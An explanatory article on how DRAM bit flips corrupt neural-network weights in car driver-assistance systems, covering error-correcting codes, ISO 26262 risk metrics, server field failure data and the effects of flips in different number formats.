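# Do Error-Correcting Memory and Range Restriction Remove the Safety Risk of DRAM Faults in Neural Networks?

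## How can a memory fault change what a neural network in a car does?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training and don't change them afterwards. Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use neural networks to locate the lane, vehicles and pedestrians in camera images. While the car drives, the weights are stored in DRAM, the main memory of the car's computer, which holds each bit as a small electric charge. A particle strike or a defect in the chip can change a stored bit. The network then computes with the wrong number, and the arithmetic itself doesn't detect the error.

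A driving system's neural networks contain many bits that can go wrong. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues counted the weights in the convolution layers (which scan an image for local patterns) of two driving systems. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, has 5.8 million, and Baidu's Apollo, which runs 19 networks, has 74 million. At 32 bits per weight, that is about 186 million bits for OpenPilot and 2.4 billion for Apollo.

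### From flash storage to a list of objects

A network that finds objects in camera images might contain a weight with the value 0.05. While the car is parked, the weight is stored in flash, which keeps its contents without power. For example, Perspectives' *Tesla Full Self Driving ASIC* lists two independent computers on Tesla's driving computer board, each with its own main chip, power supply, memory and flash. At start-up, a computer like this copies the network from flash into DRAM, because flash is too slow for a network that has to process dozens of images a second.

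Most carmakers choose LPDDR, the low-power kind of DRAM. In *An LPDDR4 Safety Model for Automotive Applications*, Steiner, Kraft and colleagues give Tesla's computer and Nvidia's Drive Xavier as examples. But they point out that DRAM comes from the consumer and server markets, where manufacturers optimise it for cost per bit and don't design it to reach a particular level of automotive safety.

To use the weight, the processor has to read it back. In the LPDDR4 system that Steiner and colleagues modelled, this goes as follows:

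- Decoders inside the memory chip select a location, and the memory array delivers 128 data bits together with 8 check bits. That is room for four 32-bit weights.
- An error-correction circuit inside the chip (on-die ECC) repairs what it can and drops the check bits.
- The data cross a bus to the memory controller, the part of the processor that manages the DRAM. The controller can apply a second code of its own. Engineers call this inline ECC when its check bits share the memory with the data.
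- The controller passes the result on to the rest of the processor.

The model allows for faults at nearly every step: in the array, in the decoders, on the bus, and in the correction circuits themselves.

The weight goes to the accelerator, circuitry that mostly multiplies and adds. NVDLA, an open accelerator design from Nvidia, has a dedicated unit that loads weights and image data into the convolution core, according to NVDLA's *Glossary And Acronyms*. NVDLA's *Unit Description* lists a 512 KB buffer there, shared by weights and intermediate values. Apollo's 74 million weights would fill about 300 MB at 32 bits each, so an accelerator with a buffer of that size has to read from DRAM repeatedly. Tesla's second-generation chip has 32 MiB in each of three cores, according to SemiAnalysis, and could keep a weight on the chip for longer, but this helps only if the weight was correct when it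 was loaded.

The accelerator multiplies the weights by numbers derived from the image, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer as intermediate values, called activations. A convolution layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so one wrong weight affects the calculation across the whole image. The network's final output is a list of boxes, each with a position, a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score.

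How much damage a flip does depends on which bit it hits. In the usual 32-bit floating-point format, some bits hold the digits of a number and others hold its exponent. A flip in the lowest digit bit changes the weight of 0.05 by less than a ten-millionth of its value. A flip in the highest exponent bit turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁷, which is so large that the other numbers the accelerator adds to it barely affect the sum. In *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), Qutub, Geissler and colleagues injected such flips into camera object detectors. Some flips made the network draw boxes around objects that were not there, and some made it miss objects that it had found without the fault.

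### Why a wrong weight stays wrong

The accelerator also keeps activations in memory, where bits can flip too. But in a network that treats each image separately, the next image overwrites the activations, while the weights stay in memory. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, included this difference in their experiments on image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture one label. They kept each weight fault in place for all 1,000 test images, reasoning that a program typically loads its weights into main memory once, and drew a new activation fault for every image.

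A passing upset is usually called a "soft error", which can mislead here because the wrong bit remains after the particle strike ends. DRAM refreshes its charges many times a second, but each refresh restores whatever value the cell now holds, right or wrong. The network doesn't write to its weights in normal running, so unless some mechanism repairs the error, it lasts until the computer reloads the network, which may not happen until the car is next started.

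In their tests of transient faults, Qutub and colleagues removed each bit flip after a single image, for weights as well as activations. That fits a disturbance on the bus better than a flipped cell in DRAM. In a separate test, they held a bit at 1 through 126 consecutive frames from a front camera. They meant this to model permanent damage, but it matches a soft error in a stored weight more closely than the single-image tests do, because the error persists across frames.

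The number of affected frames matters because a car does not normally act on a single frame. A tracking module typically follows objects from frame to frame and can smooth out a ghost that appears only once, but a ghost that stays in place looks like an obstacle. Qutub and colleagues counted a ghost as persistent when it appeared in or near the same part of the picture in at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames per second, 15 frames last half a second, which they estimated to be the critical time for reacting to a persistent false target. In one of their examples, the ghosts lasted through the entire sequence.

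### Types of fault, and what can follow from them

Engineers classify memory faults by how long they last and by what a read returns.

On duration, the chipmaker Infineon draws the line at rewriting. A new write or a reset clears a transient error, while a permanent fault stays. Alpha particles and neutrons are typical causes of transient errors. With a permanent fault, a memory cell may for instance return 1 whatever the computer writes to it. Reloading the network puts the correct weight back after a soft error, but does nothing for a stuck cell. (A cell stuck at 1 is harmless as long as the weight stored there has a 1 in that position anyway, so a new version of the network can bring an old fault to light.)

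As for what a read returns, Micron's *DRAM in Safety Critical Automotive Systems*, a white paper from a company that sells memory to carmakers, sorts the failures of LPDDR chips into these groups:

- **Single-bit errors.** One bit in a word is wrong.
- **Multi-bit errors.** Several bits are wrong, or the whole word is random. The same group takes in reads during which the chip drives no data at all, so that the controller receives only zeros.
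- **Addressing errors.** The bits are intact but belong somewhere else. The chip may return data from the wrong address. It may also have failed to carry out a write, in which case the old contents are still there.

*Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* (Buch, 2023) points out that a single fault can corrupt many bits of one read. In a neural network, this can corrupt several neighbouring weights at once. Addressing errors can also be hard to detect. Steiner and colleagues note that a faulty row decoder delivers the wrong block of data, most likely with that block's own valid check bits, so a code that only tests whether data and check bits agree misses the error. The network might then compute with weights from a different layer, or with data that were never weights.

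A fault of any type has one of three outcomes. One is that the network's output stays the same because the flipped bit mattered too little to change it. Schmedding and colleagues call this a masked fault.

A memory fault may cause a detected uncorrectable error (DUE), which the memory system reports but cannot repair. The program then normally stops, and the car has to reach a safe state. According to Micron, a car with driver assistance would switch those features off and return control to the driver, while a self-driving vehicle would most likely pull over. This is much better than an unnoticed error, but a car whose perception software stops at speed needs another way to reach the roadside, and a system that stops often is not much use.

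The remaining outcome is silent data corruption (SDC), in which either the data or the output is wrong and no mechanism reports it. Corrupted data does not always make the output wrong, since the memory can return a corrupted weight without reporting an error and the network may still detect every pedestrian.

Researchers count silent corruption differently, so published rates may not be comparable. Geissler and colleagues counted an image when the classifier labelled it correctly without the fault and wrongly with it. Qutub and colleagues counted any change in the number of false or missed objects in an image, including improvements. Both groups use "DUE" for runs in which the network's arithmetic produces infinities or undefined values. Software can easily catch these values, but they are not errors that the memory reported.

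### How the car industry measures the risk

The unit for random hardware failures is the FIT, for "failures in time". One FIT is one expected failure per billion hours of operation. That sounds negligible until one multiplies it by a fleet. Suppose a component has a rate of 10 FIT and sits in a million cars, each of which runs for 400 hours a year. The fleet accumulates 400 million hours annually, so the expected number of failures is

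10 × 10⁻⁹ per hour × 400,000,000 hours = 4 per year.

In Compliance Magazine's *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* takes 9,500 operating hours as a typical useful life. Over that time, a rate of 10 FIT gives a single car about a one in ten thousand chance of a failure. Neither number is a count of accidents, because many failures happen where they do no harm.

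How low the rate has to be depends on what a failure could cause. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles, assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Engineers set the level by rating how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how well the driver could control the hazard. For the stricter levels, the standard sets numerical limits on hardware failures. It deals with hazards caused by malfunctions, while a different standard covers cases such as a fault-free network overlooking a cyclist in fog.

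A component can satisfy the standard by rarely failing or by having its failures caught. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (2020) describes the requirement in these terms: the system must be robust to single transient, intermittent and permanent faults, either by design or through coverage from safety mechanisms such as ECC. Diagnostic coverage puts a number on the second route. It is the share of dangerous faults that a mechanism detects:

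diagnostic coverage = detected dangerous faults / all dangerous faults.

If a memory has 100 FIT of dangerous faults and a mechanism covers 90% of them, 10 FIT remain, which is the rate that gave four failures a year in the example above. The coverage figure depends on which faults are counted. A mechanism that catches every single-bit error and nothing else has 100% coverage if only single-bit errors are counted, but its coverage of all faults is just the share that are single-bit errors.

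Detection also has to come in time. The fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazard it can cause if nothing reacts, and a mechanism meant to prevent that hazard must work within it, as In Compliance Magazine explains. A routine that compared all the weights with a reference copy once a minute could find every flipped bit and still let the network process up to 1,800 images with a wrong weight. If half a second of ghost objects is enough to make the car brake, this routine is too slow to prevent the braking.

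### The defences and the question

Three kinds of protection are meant to keep a flipped bit from causing a collision. Error-correcting memory adds check bits that let the hardware find and repair certain errors before the weight reaches the accelerator. Range restriction leaves the wrong weight in place but limits the values inside the network to the interval that developers recorded in fault-free runs. Further checks on the stored weights, the computer as a whole and the driving decision are intended to catch errors that the first two miss.

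These defences reduce the risk if fewer dangerous faults get through with them than without them, but they remove it only if no realistic fault can pass every layer and lead to a hazard. Whether the remaining risk is small enough for ISO 26262 is a separate question, and the answer depends on failure rates, coverage and reaction times for a particular system. A defence can miss the standard's targets even if it stops most faults, and a car that meets them can still carry some risk. The standard defines functional safety as the "absence of unreasonable risk", and Micron acknowledges in its white paper that engineers cannot eliminate every risk from an electronic system. The question in the title is about removal, but whether the risk is small enough for ISO 26262 matters at least as much to a carmaker deciding what to build.

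## How often does DRAM fail, and how many bits go wrong at once?

An error-correcting code works on one word of data at a time, and the usual kind can repair one wrong bit per word. The number of bits that each fault corrupts therefore matters more than the number of faults. Suppose one memory chip has faults at a rate of 100 FIT, each of which flips a single bit, while another has faults at only 20 FIT, half of which corrupt several bits in the same word. The code repairs all of the first chip's errors, except in the rare case where two faults affect the same word. It cannot repair the second chip's multi-bit errors, which occur at a rate of 10 FIT.

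The simpler error-correcting code used in data centres, SEC-DED, corrects one wrong bit in a word and detects two. A stronger code, Chipkill, can rebuild the data from a chip that has failed completely. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a dissertation that reviews earlier field research, reports that Chipkill reduced errors 42-fold compared with SEC-DED. Chipkill doesn't make chips fail less often, so the improvement must come from correcting faults that corrupt more bits than SEC-DED can handle.

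Cars can't simply adopt Chipkill, because it relies on spreading each word over many chips. In LPDDR, a single chip supplies all the data of a memory channel, as Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cerberus*, a proposal for better memory codes. If that chip fails, the data can't be rebuilt from other chips.

### Micron's eight failure modes

Micron divides its three groups of LPDDR failures into eight modes, which describe what the processor would receive after something in the chip breaks. Buch, who works at Micron, estimated each mode's share of failures for a 64-gigabit LPDDR5X chip.

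| Group | What the processor receives | Share of failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single-bit | One wrong bit, in one word or in several | about 70% |
| Multi-bit | Two wrong bits, in one word or in several | about 30% for all seven remaining modes |
| Multi-bit | Many wrong bits, or random data | |
| Multi-bit | Many wrong bits, again and again, at many reads or every read | |
| Multi-bit | Only zeros, because the chip drives no data | |
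| Multi-bit | Many wrong bits after a disturbance on the shared data bus | |
| Addressing | Intact data from the wrong address | |
| Addressing | Old data, because the chip never carried out a write | |

Neither Micron nor Buch breaks down the 30% further. Buch ranks multi-bit errors second, after single-bit errors, so multi-bit errors presumably make up more than half of the 30%.

These shares come from a calculation and not from counting failures in cars. Micron's engineers proceed in four steps:

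1. They take the rate of permanent faults from a reliability handbook, using the temperatures and operating hours that ISO 26262 gives for a passenger compartment.
2. They measure the rate of transient faults from neutrons and alpha particles in experiments, and usually state the neutron rate for New York at sea level.
3. They divide the total among the blocks of the chip in proportion to the number of gates in each.
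4. They decide by "engineering judgement" how each block's rate divides among the ways in which it can fail, and add up the results to get the eight modes.

The split between single-bit and multi-bit errors depends heavily on the last two steps. A block with many gates gets a high failure rate even if its circuits are unusually robust, and another team of engineers might judge the failure modes differently. Micron considered using its qualification test data for the base rate instead, but found the results unreliable and not comparable. Micron also has a commercial interest in the estimate, because it sells memory with a safety certificate and uses the 30% figure to argue that ordinary LPDDR with a standard code is not good enough. The estimate may still be right, but this interest is a reason to look for independent data.

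The white paper also leaves out the total failure rate. Without it, 30% could mean 3 FIT or 30 FIT per chip.

### Which circuits corrupt one bit, and which corrupt many

A DRAM chip arranges its cells in rows and columns. For each read, the row decoder selects a row, and a driver raises the voltage on its wordline, the wire that opens all the cells in the row. Amplifiers then sense the cells' charges, column circuits select the requested bits, and the interface sends them to the processor. In general, a circuit that serves more cells corrupts more bits when it fails.

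A fault in a single cell affects one bit. Besides particle strikes, the causes Kim and colleagues list are charge leakage, cells whose ability to hold charge varies over time, and disturbance by repeated accesses to neighbouring rows, which an attacker can provoke deliberately. A broken column circuit affects many cells, but typically only one bit in each read, because a read takes few bits from any one column.

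Wordline drivers are worse in this respect. In DDR5, the current server memory, a read collects 8 bits from each of several blocks of cells, and neighbouring blocks share a driver, so a failed driver can corrupt up to 16 bits of one read. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 field-monitoring study by Chung and colleagues in which most DDR5 errors stayed within a region of this size. For other chip designs, Kim and colleagues put the range at about 8 to 32 bits. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) report in *RangeGuard* that one driver typically serves 32 bits of a read in HBM3, the stacked memory beside the processor in many AI computers. They add that these drivers run at raised voltage, which makes them more likely to wear out. Thirty-two neighbouring bits can hold one 32-bit weight or four 8-bit weights.

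If the row decoder fails, the chip can open the wrong row, which causes an addressing error.

Buch names the package and the periphery (the circuits around the cell array) as the biggest sources of multi-bit errors. For instance, an LPDDR channel with 16 data pins sends 32 bytes in 16 steps, so a broken connection at one pin affects 16 bits of every read. Evidence from data centres gives some support to this view. Kim and colleagues note that a substantial number of errors were still reported in one large installation of HBM3 chips with built-in error correction. They infer that these errors arose outside the part of the chip that the correction covers, for example in the interface.

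Chip designers can influence how far a fault spreads. *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults* (Criss, Bains and colleagues, 2020) describes requirements for DDR5 that confine common types of fault to known patterns of bits. The share of multi-bit errors therefore depends partly on the product, so one manufacturer's figure may not apply to another's chips.

### What server memory shows about faults

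The most detailed field data on how many bits fail at once come from DDR4 server memory. *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field*, published in 2023 by a team mainly from AMD and Google, covered chips from two manufacturers and reported that multi-bit faults were about as common as single-bit faults. Buch quoted the split as 50:50, and Schmedding and colleagues used the finding to motivate their work on protecting neural networks.

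That finding was wrong, and Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) issued a corrigendum after discovering a bug in how they had decoded the logged addresses. The bug made some errors in one column look like errors in two, so single-bit faults appeared to be two-bit faults. After the correction, about 77% of faults affect a single bit and about 23% affect several, for both manufacturers. The table groups their 16 fault types and adds up the rates.

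| Part of the chip affected | Manufacturer A, FIT per chip | Manufacturer B, FIT per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Single bit | 54.92 | 73.50 |
| One or two columns | 8.87 | 4.95 |
| All or part of one or more rows | 6.00 | 15.44 |
| A whole bank or more of the chip | 0.56 | 1.22 |
| Single word, data pin or lane | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| **Total** | **72.08** | **96.44** |

Suppose a car's computer has eight memory chips that fail at these rates, and the car runs for 9,500 hours over its life. Out of a million such cars, about 5,500 to 7,300 would have a memory fault, and in 1,300 to 1,700 of them the fault would affect more than one bit. Many of these faults would do no harm.

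The corrected 77% and Micron's 70% aren't directly comparable because they classify faults differently. Beigi and colleagues call a fault multi-bit if it affects several bits anywhere in the chip. Micron's single-bit mode includes one wrong bit in each of several words, the pattern a column fault typically produces. If column faults count as single-bit, the single-bit share in the server data rises to about 88% for manufacturer A and 81% for manufacturer B. That leaves 12% to 19% of the server faults able to corrupt several bits of one read, well below Micron's 30%. Micron's share also includes addressing errors, so the two should differ somewhat.

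Row faults can corrupt several bits of the same read, and they account for many of the errors that servers fail to correct. *Investigating Memory Failure Prediction Across CPU Architectures* (2024) compares two Intel platforms with one from Huawei and finds that most uncorrectable errors came from faults in larger structures such as rows and banks.

Beigi and colleagues also sorted the faults by duration. Only 39% of manufacturer A's faults and 28% of manufacturer B's were likely to be transient. Most of the others were intermittent, meaning they came and went, and the rest were potentially permanent. In an older study, *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, Schroeder and Pinheiro (2009) analysed two and a half years of data from a large server fleet at Google and also found that lasting defects caused more of the errors than transient faults did. If memory in cars behaves similarly, reloading the network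 from flash would fix only a minority of faults.

### Why error counts can mislead

Several operators of large data centres have published higher numbers, which Ko and colleagues collect to show that memory errors threaten neural networks. None of the numbers from these three fleets is a count of faults.

| Fleet | Memory | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 100,000 servers | DDR4 | 8 months | 0.07 errors per device per month |
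| Huawei, 15,000 specialised accelerators | HBM2 (stacked) | 2 years | 35 errors per device per month |
| Meta, 16,384 GPUs | HBM3 (stacked) | 54 days | 72 interruptions of a training run by uncorrectable errors |

One defective cell can produce an error every time the processor reads it. ByteDance's rate of 0.07 errors per month is about 96,000 per billion hours, roughly a thousand times the fault rate Beigi and colleagues found in the same generation of memory. The fleets differ, but repeated errors from the same faults probably explain most of the gap. At Facebook, the worst 1% of the servers with correctable errors produced 97.8% of all such errors over fourteen months, according to *Errors in Flash-Memory-Based Solid-State Drives* (2017), which compares flash and DRAM failures.

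The same problem affects the comparison between ByteDance and Huawei. Ko and colleagues calculate that HBM2 had about 500 times as many errors as DDR4, but caution that a permanent fault causes more errors in memory that the processor reads faster. Neither average measures how many bits were wrong at once.

Meta's figure is more informative on that point. Its GPUs could correct single-bit errors, so Ko and colleagues take each of the 72 interruptions as a multi-bit error that got past the correction. That is one every 18 hours across the installation, or roughly 3,400 FIT for each GPU, which contains dozens of memory dies. This shows that multi-bit errors occur in practice and can get through two layers of correction, but the rate doesn't apply to cars because the GPUs use HBM, which Ko and colleagues describe as less reliable than conventional DRAM. They attribute this to its high temperature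 and to the tiny vertical channels through the silicon that connect its stacked dies.

### The missing data from cars

All of these fleets are in data centres. Micron, Buch, Kim and colleagues, and Ko and colleagues cite no field study of LPDDR in vehicles, and Buch compares his estimate with field data from the DDR4 server study. Manufacturers have some evidence of their own. Micron's white paper mentions field returns among the documents engineers can use to judge an existing chip, but gives no results from them.

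Beam tests could fill part of the gap. Engineers place a chip in a neutron beam far stronger than natural radiation and record which bits flip, observing years' worth of upsets in hours. Micron uses neutron and alpha-particle experiments to get the transient part of its failure rate, but again the white paper gives no measured values. Even complete beam results would cover only transient faults, which were the minority in the server data, and would miss the broken drivers and bad connections that can keep corrupting many bits.

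Heat makes DRAM cells lose their charge faster, and a parked car in summer gets much hotter than a server hall. The passenger-compartment profile in Micron's calculation allows for this in a general way, and the company offers separate calculations for customers whose temperatures, altitudes or operating hours differ. It is unclear from these publications how much the fault rate of LPDDR in real vehicles rises with temperature, and whether the multi-bit share also rises.

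The server results on ageing are mildly reassuring. Facebook's data showed no clear tendency for older DRAM to have more errors. In the study by Beigi and colleagues, one manufacturer's chips failed at a constant rate, and the other's failed more often at first, then at a lower, steady rate. A car's 9,500 operating hours equal only 13 months of continuous server use, so these studies may well cover enough hours. But a car spreads those hours over many years of heating, cooling and vibration, which strain solder joints and other connections. If the package is one of the main sources of multi-bit errors, as Buch believes, ageing in a car could increase the errors that are hardest to correct.

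Server logs may also fail to reveal a problem specific to LPDDR. In the DDR4 modules that Beigi and colleagues examined, 18 chips contribute four bits each to a word. If one chip opens the wrong row, its four bits usually won't match those from the other chips, and the server can log an error. Steiner and colleagues point out that in LPDDR the data and check bits come from the same chip, so they can still match when the chip opens the wrong row. A fault that a server would log could therefore go undetected in a car.

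Even between the two DDR4 manufacturers, the rate of faults affecting two rows differed by a factor of about 70 (0.11 FIT against 7.6 FIT), so it would be unwise to apply such numbers to a different type of memory in a different environment. The server data do support the weaker conclusion that somewhere between a tenth and a third of DRAM faults corrupt several bits at once. This is enough to rule out single-bit correction as a complete answer, but not enough for a calculation under ISO 26262, which requires an absolute rate for the particular chip. Carmakers currently depend on the chip manufacturer's analysis for that rate.

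## What does a flipped bit in a weight do to the network's output?

Most flipped bits in a weight barely change the output, but a few can ruin it. Which bits are dangerous depends on how the computer stores the number, so a result measured in one number format can be badly wrong for another.

### Flips in a floating-point weight

Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network hardware, stores a number x as one sign bit s, eight exponent bits and seven mantissa bits. The exponent bits form a whole number e between 0 and 255, and the mantissa bits m are the digits after the binary point:

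x = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × 1.m

Ko and colleagues derive what a single flip does in each field:

- A sign flip turns x into −x, which is an error of 2|x|.
- A mantissa flip changes the weight by at most |x|/2. The highest mantissa bit adds a half to the leading 1, the next adds a quarter, and so on, so even seven flips together change the weight by less than |x|.
- A flip of exponent bit p (from 0 for the lowest to 7 for the highest) raises or lowers e by 2^p. It multiplies the weight by 2^(2^p) if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and by 2^(−2^p) if the bit goes from 1 to 0.

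The exponent factor grows with p, from 2 for the lowest bit to 256 for bit 3, 65,536 for bit 4 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for bit 7.

The weight 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so its e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the highest exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, e becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. If the next-highest bit flips from 1 to 0 instead, e falls to 62 and the weight shrinks to about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰, which is effectively zero. The shrinking flip is much less harmful because the error can't exceed the weight's original size. The network loses one term out of the hundreds or thousands in a typical sum, and developers often delete weights on purpose to make a network smaller.

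Most weights in a trained network are well below 1, and in such a weight only one of the sixteen bits can produce a huge number if it flips. Any weight smaller than 1 has an e of at most 126, so its highest exponent bit is 0. As long as that bit stays 0, e can't exceed 127 and the weight stays below 2, whichever other bits flip. The weight of 0.05 from the earlier example has an e of 122 (01111010). Flipping any of the five exponent bits that are 1 shrinks the weight. Of the three that are 0, flipping the lowest doubles the weight to 0.1, flipping the middle one raises it to 0.8, and flipping the highest raises it to 1.7 × 10³⁷.

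The usual 32-bit format has the same exponent field and sixteen more mantissa bits, so one bit in 32 is dangerous. In both formats, flipping that bit in a weight between 1 and 2 gives an e of 255, which is reserved for infinity and undefined values.

This arithmetic also shows why multi-bit faults are worse than their bit count suggests. Suppose a failed wordline driver affects 32 neighbouring bits and flips each with a probability of one half, as Ko and colleagues assume in their simulations. The 32 bits hold two bfloat16 weights, and the chance that the highest exponent bit flips in at least one of them is 75%. With a single random flip among the 32 bits, that chance is about 6%.

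### Flips in an 8-bit integer weight

Many deployed networks store their weights as 8-bit integers (INT8). In this process, called quantisation, developers divide the range of a layer's weights into 255 equal steps and store each weight as a whole number of steps from −128 to 127.

Flipping bit k changes the stored number by 2^k steps, so the largest change from one flip is 128 steps, about half the range. If a layer's weights run from −0.5 to 0.5, a step is about 0.004 and the computer stores 0.05 as 13 (00001101). Flipping the highest bit gives −115, and the weight becomes −0.45. Its magnitude is nine times the original and its sign is wrong, but another weight in the layer might have the same value. Even flipping all eight bits can't push the weight outside the range.

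However, an integer weight has fewer bits that don't matter. In this example, half of its bits change the weight by more than its own size when they flip, compared with three of the sixteen bits in bfloat16.

Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, measured both effects in a network small enough to test completely. The network steers a small robot using three proximity sensors and has five neurons in its middle layer. They stored the weights in three formats and flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time.

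| Format | Flips that changed an output | Share of those changes above 5%, by layer |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 6.2% | 13% and 4% |
| Bfloat16 | 10.2% | 16% and 5% |
| INT8 | 2.6% | 75% and 66% |

INT8 has the best figure in the middle column and the worst in the last. Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all flips that changed an output by more than 5%: about 0.6% for 32-bit floating point, 1.2% for bfloat16 and 1.9% for INT8. But an INT8 network has only a quarter as many bits as a 32-bit one. Per 100 weights, the number of bits whose flip caused a large change is about 18 for 32-bit floating point, 19 for bfloat16 and 15 for INT8. Gracia-Morán and colleagues conclude that the smaller formats are more robust in practice because they occupy less memory. By this calculation, INT8 has a small advantage over 32-bit floating point and bfloat16 has none.

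The floating-point formats probably do better in the robot's network than they would in many camera networks, though. The robot's network passes every sum through a hyperbolic tangent, which limits the result to between −1 and 1, so a weight of 10³⁷ can't produce a huge output. Many camera networks use activation functions with no upper limit.

An INT8 network can still fail if several bits flip in the wrong places. Gracia-Morán and colleagues cite earlier research in which corrupting 13 of about 93 million bits made the image classifier ResNet-18 collapse. ResNet-18 has roughly 11.7 million weights, so 93 million bits implies 8 bits per weight.

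Some experiments leave out the worst integer flips. Those in *AFarePart* (2025), which presents a method for dividing a network among several accelerators, flip only the lowest bits of quantised weights, on the grounds that these faults are more common in low-power devices. That might be true of circuits that run at reduced voltage. In DRAM, however, the cells that hold a weight's highest and lowest bits are built alike, and a particle is equally likely to hit either.

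### Which formats do car computers use?

The table shows how a weight of 0.05 changes when its highest exponent bit flips, or its highest bit for INT8.

| Format | Exponent bits | 0.05 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, bfloat16 | 8 | 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 5 | about 3,300 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8), wide-range version | 5 | about 3,000 |
| 8-bit floating point (FP8), finer version | 4 | 13 |
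| INT8, weights from −0.5 to 0.5 | none | −0.45 |

Developers usually rescale weights before storing them as FP8, which shifts these values. The worst error differs by almost 38 orders of magnitude between the top and bottom rows. A weight of 10³⁷ soon leads to infinities that software can catch, while a weight of 13 or −0.45 does less damage but can't be caught this way.

Car computers support several of these formats. NVIDIA rates its Drive Orin computer at 254 trillion INT8 operations per second. For the newer Drive Thor, it lists INT8 and floating point at 32, 16, 8 and 4 bits. NVIDIA presented FP8 as a new data type for cars and argued that developers had been losing accuracy when they moved down from 32-bit floating point. BYD, Volvo, Xiaomi and several other carmakers are building on Thor, according to NVIDIA's *Take It for a Spin*. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based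 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenPilot stored its weights as 32-bit floating point in version 0.8.9 and as FP16 in version 0.10.3.

A carmaker may not use every number format its chip supports, and one network can use different formats in different layers. But if developers move from INT8 to FP8, the weights regain an exponent field, where a single flipped bit can multiply a weight by 256 or more. A bit-flip analysis of the INT8 version would then no longer apply.

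### At what error rate does a network stop working?

A corrupted weight affects the output only through the sums it enters. If the activation it multiplies is zero, the product is zero and the fault has no effect at that position. Otherwise, an enormous weight dominates every sum it enters, and the next layer mixes those sums into all of its results. The error from a moderately wrong weight may be negligible next to the other terms.

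Ko and colleagues measured the overall effect in three networks with bfloat16 weights, the image classifier ResNet-50 and two of Meta's Llama language models. They flipped random bits at a chosen bit error rate (BER), the fraction of stored bits that are wrong, and repeated the test 100 times at each rate. They scored ResNet-50 on photographs and the Llama models on multiple-choice questions with four options, where guessing gives 25%. The last column of the table estimates how many weights would have a flipped highest exponent bit at the rate in the column before it. This estimate is not from their paper.

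| Network | Weights | Some runs fail at a BER of | Most or all runs fail at | Weights with highest exponent bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 26 million | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 1 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 8 billion | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |

Ko and colleagues conclude that language models can be far more fragile than image networks. Size alone could account for much of the difference, because each of the three networks fails about as often as at least one of its weights would have the dangerous bit flipped, and Llama-3.1-8B has 300 times as many weights as ResNet-50. Ko and colleagues suggest that the transformer design is responsible, and it may well be part of the explanation. A transformer lets each word of the text influence the others and carries values forward from layer to layer, so one extreme value can spread widely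 and persist.

A further test on Llama-3.2-1B confirms the arithmetic for individual bit positions. Flips in sign or mantissa bits had no significant effect until the rate reached 10⁻⁵, even though a tenth of that rate already produces more than 150,000 flips per trial in the chosen bit position. With flips only in the highest exponent bit, 10 of 100 trials fell nearly to the level of guessing at a rate of 10⁻¹¹, which is about 1.5 flips per trial. At 10⁻¹², one of 100 trials collapsed, with about 15 flips across all the trials. A single flip can therefore destroy the model, but only about one in fifteen flips of the highest exponent bit did.

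These collapses are poor evidence about stored weights, however, because Ko and colleagues also injected flips into activations. Llama-3.2-1B has about 1 billion weights, but the test involved 156 billion activations, so more than 99% of the flips would have hit activations. At a flip rate of 10⁻¹¹, all 100 trials together would have had about one flipped weight, too few to explain ten collapses.

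Bit error rates can also make a test look more realistic than it is. One wrong bit in OpenPilot's convolution weights is a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (Raji, Zaree and Soroush, 2025) tested a small digit-recognition network at rates including 1% and 10%, and at both of these its answers were no better than random guesses. At 1%, OpenPilot would have nearly two million wrong bits. Such high rates may be useful for comparing protection methods under stress, but a working DRAM chip would produce far fewer errors.

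### Why nobody can test every bit

The obvious way to find the dangerous bits in a driving system is to flip each one and observe the effect. In *Aspis*, Schmedding and colleagues counted how many tests this would take for the convolution weights of OpenPilot and Apollo.

| Bits flipped within one weight | OpenPilot | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| One | 186 million | 2.4 billion |
| Two | 5.8 billion | 74 billion |
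| Three | 173 billion | 2.2 trillion |

The counts for two and three bits are too high because they treat the same bits in a different order as separate cases. There are half as many distinct pairs (2.9 billion for OpenPilot) and a sixth as many distinct triples. But the counts also include only flips within a single weight, which makes them far too low, since a DRAM fault can affect neighbouring weights together. OpenPilot has about 17 million billion possible pairs if the two flips can be anywhere in its convolution weights.

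Zhao and colleagues test each fault in a simulated drive of up to 60 seconds. At 60 seconds each, testing every single-bit flip in OpenPilot would take about 350 years of simulated driving, and testing every pair of flips within one weight would take about 5,500 years. Using more computers would finish the tests sooner, but these estimates cover only one road in one kind of weather, and a flip that has no effect on a straight road may matter in a bend.

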